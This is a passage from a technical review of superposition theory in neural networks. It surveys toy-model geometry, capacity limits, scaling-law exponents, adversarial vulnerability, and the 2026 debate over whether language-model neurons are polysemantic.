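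The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second measures the interference between features whose directions overlap. In this linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions has no net benefit. With a ReLU, negative false readings become zero, so they add no error when only one feature is active. A negative constant in b can also remove small positive false readings, but it shrinks the true ones.

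### Two features in one dimension

In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A one-dimensional layer stores f₁ as +1 and f₂ as −1, so its value is h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

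| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Decoder's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 |

The decoder makes a mistake only when both features are active, so the average squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p). The share of variance that the decoder explains is therefore

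R² = 1 − p² / p(1 − p) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

which is 0.89 when p is 0.1, 0.99 when p is 0.01, and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. The most variance it can explain is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. The covariance of f₁ and h is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

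whatever the value of p. Whenever f₂ becomes active, h falls by 1 and the linear decoder lowers its estimate of f₁, which has not changed. Making the features rarer makes these false alarms rarer, but it makes the real appearances of f₁ rarer by the same factor. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

The alternative is to give the whole dimension to f₁ and always output 0 for f₂. The total error is then p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below one half. If the decoder outputs f₂'s average value instead of 0, sharing is better only when p is below one third. At p = 0.01, sharing cuts the error about fiftyfold in both cases.

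### What the trained toy models did

This calculation compares arrangements chosen by hand, and training might have found a different one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

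To find out how sudden these changes are, Elhage and colleagues went back to the model with two features and one dimension, and varied both the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. They calculated the loss for three arrangements: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, and storing both in opposite directions. The best arrangement switched abruptly wherever two loss curves crossed, and the trained networks showed much the same boundaries. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

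Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, but two of their comments add complications. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version of the two-feature case exactly and found an arrangement beyond the original three, in which both features point the same way and the network confuses them. It appears when both features are common and important. The Redwood researchers found that the phase diagram looks quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU.

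The most striking result is geometric. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is feature i's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. If three unit-length directions are evenly spaced around a plane, any two overlap by −1/2, so Dᵢ = 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, meaning that three features share two dimensions. As the sparsity changed, the fractions clustered at particular values instead of varying smoothly: 3/4 (four features at the corners of a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (eight features in a twisted cube called a square antiprism). Several of these shapes also solve the classic physics problem of arranging electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible.

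These fractions are exact numbers, as Hodgkin and Huxley's impulse speed was, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that the pattern was "too elegant to be true" of networks in general. They had reason to doubt it, because in their own experiments features that tend to occur together moved to perpendicular directions and features that never do moved to opposite ones. According to Shi and colleagues, a similar toy model with a quadratic objective (Scherlis and colleagues, 2022) favours one large group of overlapping features over many small shapes. In other toy models, correlated features form clusters and rings. The fractions therefore seem specific to one combination of data, activation function and loss.

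### How many features fit

The capacity results give the number of features a layer could hold under the best possible arrangement, regardless of training. That number depends on how one reads the features back.

At most m directions in m dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give the standard proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Each direction's entries are chosen at random from +1/√m and −1/√m. The overlap of two such directions is an average of m random signs, and the chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). This chance shrinks so quickly with m that its sum over all pairs of features stays small. With about 6,450 dimensions, the proof guarantees a 99% chance that a million directions all have overlaps below 0.1. The same guarantee for a billion directions takes about 9,200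 dimensions, which is less than 50% more for a thousand times as many features.

Interference from all the active features adds up, so small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee an accurate reading. If k features are active and each overlap is below μ, the total error can approach kμ. To keep the error below a tolerance ε, μ must be at most ε/k, and the width then grows as k² log n.

Compressed sensing, which engineers developed to reconstruct signals from few measurements, needs less width. The decoder searches among all the feature lists that would have produced h and picks the one whose values have the smallest total size. With suitable directions, this recovers every list of up to k active features exactly, and the required width grows only as k log(n/k). But the search is a long calculation, and a network's next layer has only one linear step and an activation function. *From superposition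 to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) adds that compressed sensing assumes the decoder knows the directions, whereas interpretability researchers have to learn them from the activations. It also cites a proof that ordinary sparse autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery.

Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions lets a single linear decoder work with as small a width as the search. The width a linear decoder needs grows almost as fast as the square of k.

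| Task | Width needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Fit n directions with all overlaps below μ | (log n) / μ² |
| Recover any k active features by searching | k log(n/k) |
| Recover any k active features with one linear map | Between (k² / log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |

Doubling the number of active features thus roughly doubles the width needed for the search but roughly quadruples it for a linear decoder. Adding a constant and an activation function to the linear decoder barely helps. The ReLU helped much more in the two-feature example because we judged that decoder by its average performance. Garg and colleagues require the decoder to succeed on every input with up to k active features, and the ReLU decoder in that example fails whenever both features are active.

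Their paper also shows that superposition does not require features to be stored in nearly perpendicular directions, which had looked like a simple prediction of the theory. The direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it, and each reading direction only has to be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features. The storage directions themselves can all be nearly parallel. They must spread out only if both kinds of direction have lengths close to 1. So finding that two features' storage directions are far from perpendicular does not show that one feature disturbs readings of the other.

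All these formulas allow the number of features to grow exponentially with width, but only if k stays fixed. If each feature is active on a fixed share p of inputs, k is about pn, so it grows with the number of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the width. Ignoring the constant, the search formula gives about 22 features per dimension when each is active on 1% of inputs, and about 145 when each is active on 0.1%.

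### The width at which a network represents everything

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied capacity and training together. They used the same toy model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the width. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one whose directions had substantial length and one whose directions had almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. As the width grew, more features joined the first group until the network represented them all. Even the narrow networks used superposition, since they always represented more features than they had dimensions.

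To predict where the change is complete, Guo and colleagues compared two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same amount at any width. Representing it adds interference, which increases with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer widens. If E is the average number of active features, the costs become comparable at a width of about

m* ~ E log(n/E)

or roughly 265 for their example, before multiplying by a constant of order 1. Measurements on trained networks with different values of E agreed with this formula. It has the same form as the compressed-sensing limit, although Guo and colleagues derived it from the cost of interference and not from any recovery procedure.

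The transition is gradual, unlike the abrupt switch with two features. The overlaps have the statistics of random directions, so the theory of large toy models does not need the triangles and pentagons. The loss follows different rules on the two sides of the transition, which matters for the superposition account of scaling laws. When some features are more common than others, as they surely are in language, the network represents the common ones first and needs more width to represent them all.

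### Computing with overlapping features

So far the network has only had to reproduce its input, but a useful layer must combine features into new ones, for example by detecting that a text is both in French and about cooking. As a first step, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. A separate circuit for each feature needs two neurons, one for positive and one for negative values. Every neuron served a single feature when the features were dense but many when they were very sparse, and even then the network computed useful approximations.

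*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the computation in these early toy models as largely trivial. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied a harder task in which the network receives a list of pairs of features and must report whether both features in each pair are active. They proved that a network needs a width of at least about √(n log n) to be able to handle every list of n pairs.

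The proof works by counting. Four pairs can be matched to four outputs in 24 ways, and each setting of the weights can implement only one of them. The weights must therefore have at least 24 distinguishable settings, which takes about 4.6 bits. For n pairs, the number of bits grows as n log n. A layer of m neurons connected to another m has m² weights, so if each weight holds a few bits and the number of layers is fixed, m² must grow at least as fast as n log n. Storage has no comparable requirement, since it does not involve specifying which features combine with which. Going from a million features to a billion multiplies the width needed for computation by nearly 40, but multiplies the width needed for storage by about 1.5 if the number of active features stays fixed.

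Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit and makes no errors when at most two inputs are active. One of its methods sends each input to groups of neurons that the outputs partly share. Researchers later found signs of the same routing in small networks trained normally.

Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to networks that must be able to handle an arbitrary list. A narrower network can be enough for a regular task. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a much narrower network that detects every possible pair, a task with a very short description. The facts that a language model memorizes look more like an arbitrary list, but nobody has shown that its computations as a whole do. Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random networks make every pair readable by a linear map. A successful probe for "French and about cooking" may therefore have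 found a pair that the network did not learn to represent during training.

It is also unclear when training produces this kind of computation. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features, and the network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that a side path in the network had mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the side path removed, the network ignored half the features when training minimized squared error. When training minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network handled all 100.

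Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. An intervention supported this account of the mechanism. When the experimenters copied one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested, although the outputs were about a fifth too small. This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, but whether the network did so depended on the loss. Language models usually train on yet another loss, and the theory cannot yet predict the result.

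### Superposition without polysemantic neurons, and the reverse

Superposition and polysemanticity are different properties, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features, while superposition concerns overlap between feature directions, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, each with its own neuron, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons are now polysemantic because each responds to both features. But the overlap of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers them both. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition using only directions. Under their definition, features are in superposition if each overlaps with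 at least one other and a single decoder can recover them all to a stated accuracy.

Polysemantic neurons can also appear by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes gave two features the same neuron, and a training penalty that favours sparse activity kept them there. Adding neurons to such a network may not separate the features, whereas the basic theory implies that adding neurons should reduce superposition.

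Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. In the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special role, features can overlap without involving any neuron. In a layer of neurons, storing more features than there are neurons forces some neurons to be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, so counting polysemantic neurons cannot show how much superposition a network has. The 2026 dispute over what individual neurons represent also involves this difference between polysemanticity and superposition.

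### Compactness and the reach of the theory

The core of the theory is that networks represent features as directions, most features are inactive on most inputs, and a nonlinear step removes enough of the interference to make overlap worthwhile. These three claims imply the switch from dropping features to overlapping them and, given a decoder, the capacity limits.

However, almost every more specific result needs extra assumptions. The geometry depends on which features occur together, the activation function and the exact objective. Whether a network computes in superposition depends on the task and on how training penalizes errors. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have called "capacity". Superposition therefore only partly meets the compactness criterion, for much the same reason as efficient coding.

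The capacity limits are theorems that hold for any vectors meeting their conditions, so no experiment on a language model could refute them. Elhage, Guo and their colleagues found the pentagons and the critical width in trained toy models, and supported these findings with calculations as well as measurements. Neither kind of result establishes the empirical claim that language models store more features than they have dimensions, and do so because their features are sparse.

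Predicting the width a real network needs requires knowing how many features it has, how often each is active and how much each matters to the loss. Elhage and colleagues listed how to estimate importance and sparsity in real models among their open questions. The numbers from a sparse autoencoder depend partly on the researcher, who chooses the size of its dictionary and, in some versions, how many directions are active at once. For ten million features with 50 active at once, the formulas without their constants give a width of about 600 for a searching decoder and between about 8,000 and 40,000 for a linear one. A model several thousand dimensions wide has ample room by the first figure and too little by the second, so its success would not contradict the theory on either reading.

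Laughlin had an advantage with the fly's eye, because he could measure natural scenes without assuming anything about the cell whose response he wanted to predict. A comparable test of superposition would need features whose frequencies researchers know before examining the network. They could generate artificial text from a known set of features, train language models of several widths on it, and check whether the models begin to represent every feature near the width given by Guo and colleagues' formula.

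## Superposition as an explanation of scaling laws and adversarial examples

Superposition implies a specific rate at which a language model's errors shrink as the model gets wider. Researchers can measure this rate, even though they cannot count the model's features.

### What a scaling law is

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A scaling law is an equation for how the loss falls as the model, its training data or its computing budget grows. For a model of width m it has the form

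L = C/m^β + L₀

where L₀ is the loss that remains at any width, partly because text is never fully predictable. The exponent β sets the pace. If β is 1, doubling the width halves the first term, and if β is 0.2, doubling the width cuts it by only 13%.

Between 2017 and 2022, several groups found that loss follows such power laws over many orders of magnitude in model size, data and compute (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026, *On the origin of neural scaling laws*). Engineers use these equations to plan training runs, but the exponents came from fitting curves to trained models, and theorists still disagree about what explains them.

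### From overlapping directions to an exponent of one

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived the width exponent from interference. The squared entries of a random direction of length 1 in m dimensions add up to 1. No entry is favoured, so each square averages 1/m. If we rotate the coordinate system so that a second feature's direction lies along the first axis, the overlap between the two directions is the first entry of the random one, so its mean square is 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m, which is roughly 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and 0.016 at 4,000.

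Suppose only the second feature is active, with value v. The reading of the first should be 0 but is v times the overlap, so its average squared error is v²/m. Summing the errors over a fixed number of other features does not change the 1/m dependence. The ReLU and its added constant remove some of the error, but Liu and colleagues argue that they do not change how it depends on m. In their experiments, having more features active at once raised C but did not change β.

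The directions a model learns are not random, but their mean squared overlap cannot be much lower than that of random directions. The Welch bound implies that the mean squared overlap of n directions in m dimensions is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 0.00098, compared with 0.001 for random directions.

The result is different in what Liu and colleagues call weak superposition, where a network gives its m most common features perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a > 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(a−1). So β is a − 1 and depends entirely on the data.

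Liu and colleagues compared weak and strong superposition in toy models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Ordinary decay produced weak superposition. When they reversed it, so that training pushed the length of each feature's vector towards 1, the network represented every feature. The loss then followed a power law in width, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different feature frequency curves. Under weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

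The exponent β is not 1 for every distribution. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps small, and when frequencies fall off steeply (large a), the rarer features crowd together and dominate the loss. Across the experiments, β was close to the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so it began to rise once a passed 1.5. Liu and colleagues explain the two extremes but inferred the rule itself from the results.

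### The comparison with real language models

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature. A model's last matrix, the language-model head, has one row per token. The model scores each token by multiplying its final activation vector by that token's row. More than 50,000 rows fit into a few thousand dimensions at most, so they must overlap. No row had a length near zero, which suggests that the models don't ignore any tokens.

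In all sixteen combinations of text collection and token vocabulary tested, the frequency of the i-th most common token was close to proportional to 1/i. This means a is near 1, so strong superposition implies β = 1, and doubling the model's width would halve the loss. Under weak superposition, with 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would cut the loss by only about 18%.

They then measured the losses of four families of open-weight models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text. The fit had eighteen adjustable numbers: one C and one β shared by all the models, and a separate constant for each of the sixteen combinations of family and text. It gave β = 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family that DeepMind described in 2022, published figures imply 0.88 ± 0.06. These values are 9% and 12% below 1, or about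 two standard errors each. The error in Hodgkin and Huxley's predicted impulse speed was roughly the same percentage.

This is good agreement for such a simple argument, but its features are tokens, not the concepts that interpretability researchers hope to find. Shi and colleagues point out that the overlap measurements cover only the head, not the intermediate layers. Even in the head, the squared overlaps followed 1/m so noisily that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

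The agreement was also not a forecast, because the Chinchilla exponent and the widths of the models were already public and anyone could have worked out 0.88 before the derivation existed. Liu and colleagues did not tune the toy model to reach that value, which counts in their favour. However, they also cite earlier theories that explain a 1/m fall in loss differently, with many parameters doing the same job and their independent errors averaging out. They consider those theories a poor fit for language models, which have far more to represent than they have room for.

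Depth complicates the comparison, because the wider models in these families usually have more layers too. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, therefore gave depth ℓ and the amount of training data D their own terms:

L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3) + L₀

Only the first term comes from superposition. The paper attributes the second to layers averaging out one another's errors, and the third to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, the sum of the first two terms is smallest when width and depth stay in a constant ratio. Width and depth then both grow as the cube root of model size, and the loss from these two terms falls with an exponent of 1/3. The measured exponent for Chinchilla is 0.35 ± 0.02.

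With the exponents fixed in advance, the formula fitted the Pythia and Chinchilla losses well, although Liu and Gore concede that Pythia's range of sizes is too narrow to show much about width and depth. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, and their results agree less well with the formula. They trained language models of 152 shapes and found that the best depth grew as the 0.46 power of model size, while the formula predicts the 0.33 power. This casts some doubt on the formula but doesn't refute it, because their largest models had only 50 million parameters and Liu and Gore claim accuracy only for large, well-trained models.

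### Rival explanations and a test that could separate them

Most theorists trace scaling laws to power laws in the data. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the 1/i pattern of word frequencies, derives how vocabulary and then information grow with text length, and from these derives a scaling law for the loss. Enoch and Dohmatob's *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) comes closest to the superposition account. Their model predicts each token from the previous one through a narrow layer of fixed random directions, and they derive its loss from the layer's width, the vocabulary size and the steepness of the word frequencies. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. Enoch and Dohmatob suggest that uneven word frequencies may underlie the scaling, whereas in Liu and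 colleagues' account the frequencies hardly matter below a threshold. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained scaling laws from sequences generated on random graphs, without power laws in the data, so a power law in the loss does not by itself favour either explanation.

The most impressive prediction in this literature does not depend on superposition. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. From these they calculated, with no adjustable constants, how loss should fall as the amount of data grows, and the prediction closely matched the results of models trained from scratch on two very different datasets. Laughlin's work on the fly's eye had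 followed the same order of measuring, predicting and then testing. The result is about data rather than model width, so it does not contradict the superposition account, but it sets a standard for testing that account.

For a test of that quality, researchers could train language models of several widths but equal depth on artificial text whose token frequencies fall as 1/i^1.2, and again on text where they fall as 1/i^1.4. Strong superposition predicts a width exponent of 1 both times, while a model that dropped its rarest tokens would give 0.2 and then 0.4. Weakening superposition with weight decay should move the exponent from 1 towards 0.2 on the first text and towards 0.4 on the second. Steeper frequencies would make a poorer test because m²/2 is usually larger than the vocabulary in language models, and toy models in that condition fell short of the 2(a − 1) rule. Shi and colleagues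 also call for experiments that change width or feature statistics to test whether interference predicts the loss.

### Superposition and the pace of training

Loss also falls as a power of training time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied this in a small network trained on 1,024 features. Feature i appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, and the network learns to multiply it by 1/i^b.

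If every feature has its own dimension, the network learns the common ones first. Learning feature i takes a time proportional to i^a, so by time t the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features. Summing the loss from all the others gives

L ∝ t^(−(a + 2b − 1)/a)

With a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is only 0.09. When Chen and colleagues compressed the features into 512 or fewer random dimensions, the exponent during the middle of training was about 1 for every combination of a and b they tried. Overlap mixes the features, so the network improves on all of them at once instead of one after another. Chen and colleagues found the value of 1 experimentally and could not derive it.

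The training-time exponent in Chen's network also does not match language models. Liu and Gore fitted this exponent at between 0.31 and 0.37 in four Pythia models, and they explain those values by the softmax without mentioning overlap. Chen's network has no softmax and minimizes squared error, so the mismatch doesn't refute superposition, but the speed of language-model training can't be counted as a success for the theory.

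### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly, but a network no longer does. Attacks designed for one network often fool others too. Interference between features may explain why such small changes can fool a network. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the changes so that their unwanted effects on one target feature add up.

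The overlaps determine how much this helps the attacker. Let ε be the total length of the change to the features. Before any ReLU, the attacker can move the reading of one feature by at most ε times the square root of the sum of that feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. If all directions are perpendicular, the sum is 1. If 1,000 features share 100 dimensions at random, the sum is about 1 + 999/100, or 11, so the attacker can move the reading 3.3 times as far. For directions of length 1, this sum is the reciprocal of Dᵢ, the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives. Vulnerability should therefore rise with the number of features per dimension. It did in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, where it more than tripled as superposition formed. They were reluctant to extend the conclusion to real networks, whose vulnerability has other possible explanations.

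Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. In a network made of two linear steps, the most efficient way to turn class j into class k is to change the input in proportion to

Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where E is the matrix that turns inputs into activation vectors and w_k is the direction for class k. A standard attack program, which finds its way by trial and gradient, produced almost the same changes. Its cosine similarity with the formula was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where random changes scored 0. However, the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so this match says little about overlap.

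Two other results are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the predicted class without also changing the true one. When correlations in the input pushed separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of directions, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. In image classifiers with a narrowed layer near the end, attacks followed the pattern of overlaps more closely as the layer became narrower. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

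### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked inputs until it resists them. If attacks exploit the overlap between features, this training should reduce that overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed this in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Some of the trained models were more robust than their number of features per dimension implied, so the amount of superposition did not fully explain robustness.

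They then studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder directions from 126 to 351, but a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, since adversarial training could make activations easier to reconstruct in other ways. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition directly in a real network to test whether robustness would change as a result.

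Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether the reduction always happens. They measured each autoencoder direction's share of total activity and took the exponential of the shares' entropy as the effective number of features. Four directions with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this number by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which closely tracked the true amount in toy models.

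Adversarial training did not always lower the effective number of features. The number rose by up to 100% in networks trained to sort images into two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten classes. It also fell in narrow networks and rose in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity, because a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without loses features. Gorton and Lewis's classifiers had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so they may have lacked spare capacity.

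The original account could be consistent with this, because a network might represent more features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less. But it doesn't predict when the number of features will increase, and Bereska and colleagues found patterns that their own version doesn't explain. In some networks, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. Their feature count also depends on how well the autoencoder works, so it is safer for comparing similar networks than for establishing how many features any of them has.

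### Scores for prediction and testing

Superposition partly meets the standard for quantitative predictions. The predicted exponent for how loss scales with model width roughly matches real language models, whereas none of the toy-model geometry produced such a match. But this is only one number, and it concerns tokens at the output. The precise results on adversarial attacks come from small or specially narrowed networks.

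Superposition also partly passes on risky tests, but only barely. The width exponent could be calculated from published figures before anyone derived it, and other theories give the same value. Adversarial training was a fairer test because the expected result might easily not have appeared, and in many of the networks it didn't. The score is no lower because the control with perpendicular directions and the rise in transfer between networks both came out as the theory requires when experimenters changed the overlap themselves.

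## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition partly to explain why individual neurons in large language models so rarely seemed to correspond to single features. In their account, a layer with too few neurons for its features spreads a feature over several neurons that also serve unrelated features, and later parts of the network recover it from the combination. Confirming this mechanism requires finding both steps in a real network with a method that does not assume them. In late 2026, several groups re-examined the neurons of language models and reported that most of them have one main function.

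### The original evidence

The standard example came from *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detected cars by combining windows, car bodies and wheels. This neuron excited several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which freed the car neuron's place for something else, and that later layers could read the combination back out. Many researchers took this circuit, along with the neuron that responded to both cats and cars, as convincing evidence that networks pack unrelated things together.

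Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer produced more than 4,000 directions, many of them easy to describe, such as those for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. If each direction is a feature, the layer holds about eight features per neuron. In the same year, OpenAI researchers used one language model to explain another's neurons and counted about 1.7% of them as interpretable by their most generous measure.

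Anthropic then applied autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and published the results in 2024 in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The largest dictionary had 34 million directions. Strengthening a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge made the model describe itself as the bridge. But the project assumed linear representation and superposition, so neither the directions nor their number can confirm either idea.

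### Controls that weaken the autoencoder evidence

As a control, researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. By automated ratings, the resulting directions were about as easy to describe as those from trained transformers. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, in scrambled form, and an autoencoder can find a direction in it for a particular word or topic. The overlapping features may already be present in the text and be preserved by the random layers, or the random layers may create some of the overlap.

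Some directions in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual average scores do not distinguish them from directions that any random network would have.

A second control restricts the autoencoder instead of the network. Each direction in the dictionary starts at random and has to stay close to where it started, so training mostly adjusts when the autoencoder uses it. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on common tests. Nearly random directions are unlikely to be the network's own features, so a high score on those tests is poor evidence that ordinary training has found those features.

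Autoencoders also lose a lot of what the network computes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate extrapolates from scaling laws. A seemingly small increase in loss can be serious because a good model has little avoidable loss left, and reducing it even slightly takes a lot more computing power.

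The success of autoencoders was therefore much weaker evidence for superposition than it seemed in 2023, though superposition may still be present.

### Cammarata's rereading of the old examples

In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the original interpretation of the car circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported that nothing in later layers reads the supposed combination of dog neurons. The car detector feeds neurons in the next layer because they share parts, as in any layered network, and "car" is not hidden there for later use. Cammarata adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the required shape.

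According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in MIT Technology Review, he also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. This can be checked, because the neuron should then respond to V shapes in pictures with no cat or car, and respond less to cats and cars when something covers the V.

The more important evidence comes from a retrained InceptionV1. Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to design faults that made the later layers learn badly and to weak tools for visualizing what neurons respond to. After he added standard architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

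Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. This is close to a direct test of superposition, which implies that each neuron in a smaller network should serve more unrelated features. He found instead that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to all cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. The result counts against superposition as an explanation of this network, though it rests on one type of image classifier and on judgements about which neurons are easy to interpret.

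For language models, Cammarata proposes that a neuron first detects one thing during training and later detects related things too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might take "iy" and "do it yourself" for an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and says it accounts for most of the remaining neurons that look polysemantic.

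### What 90% of neuron poles means

Cammarata's best-known estimate is that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most recent language models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and combines them as

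a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The first factor acts as a gate, which is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is large and positive. The second factor, u, can be positive or negative. With g = 3, the gate is about 2.86, so u = 2 gives an activation a of about 5.7 and u = −2 gives about −5.7. The neuron multiplies a fixed direction w by a and adds the result to the residual stream, so it can push the stream in opposite directions for two different kinds of input.

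Counting the poles separately makes sense if later layers treat them as separate signals. But a neuron whose positive pole detects one thing and whose negative pole detects something unrelated then counts as two clean poles, even though it stores two features in one number, as in the simplest toy example of superposition. The share of clean poles therefore doesn't show how many neurons hold two unrelated features.

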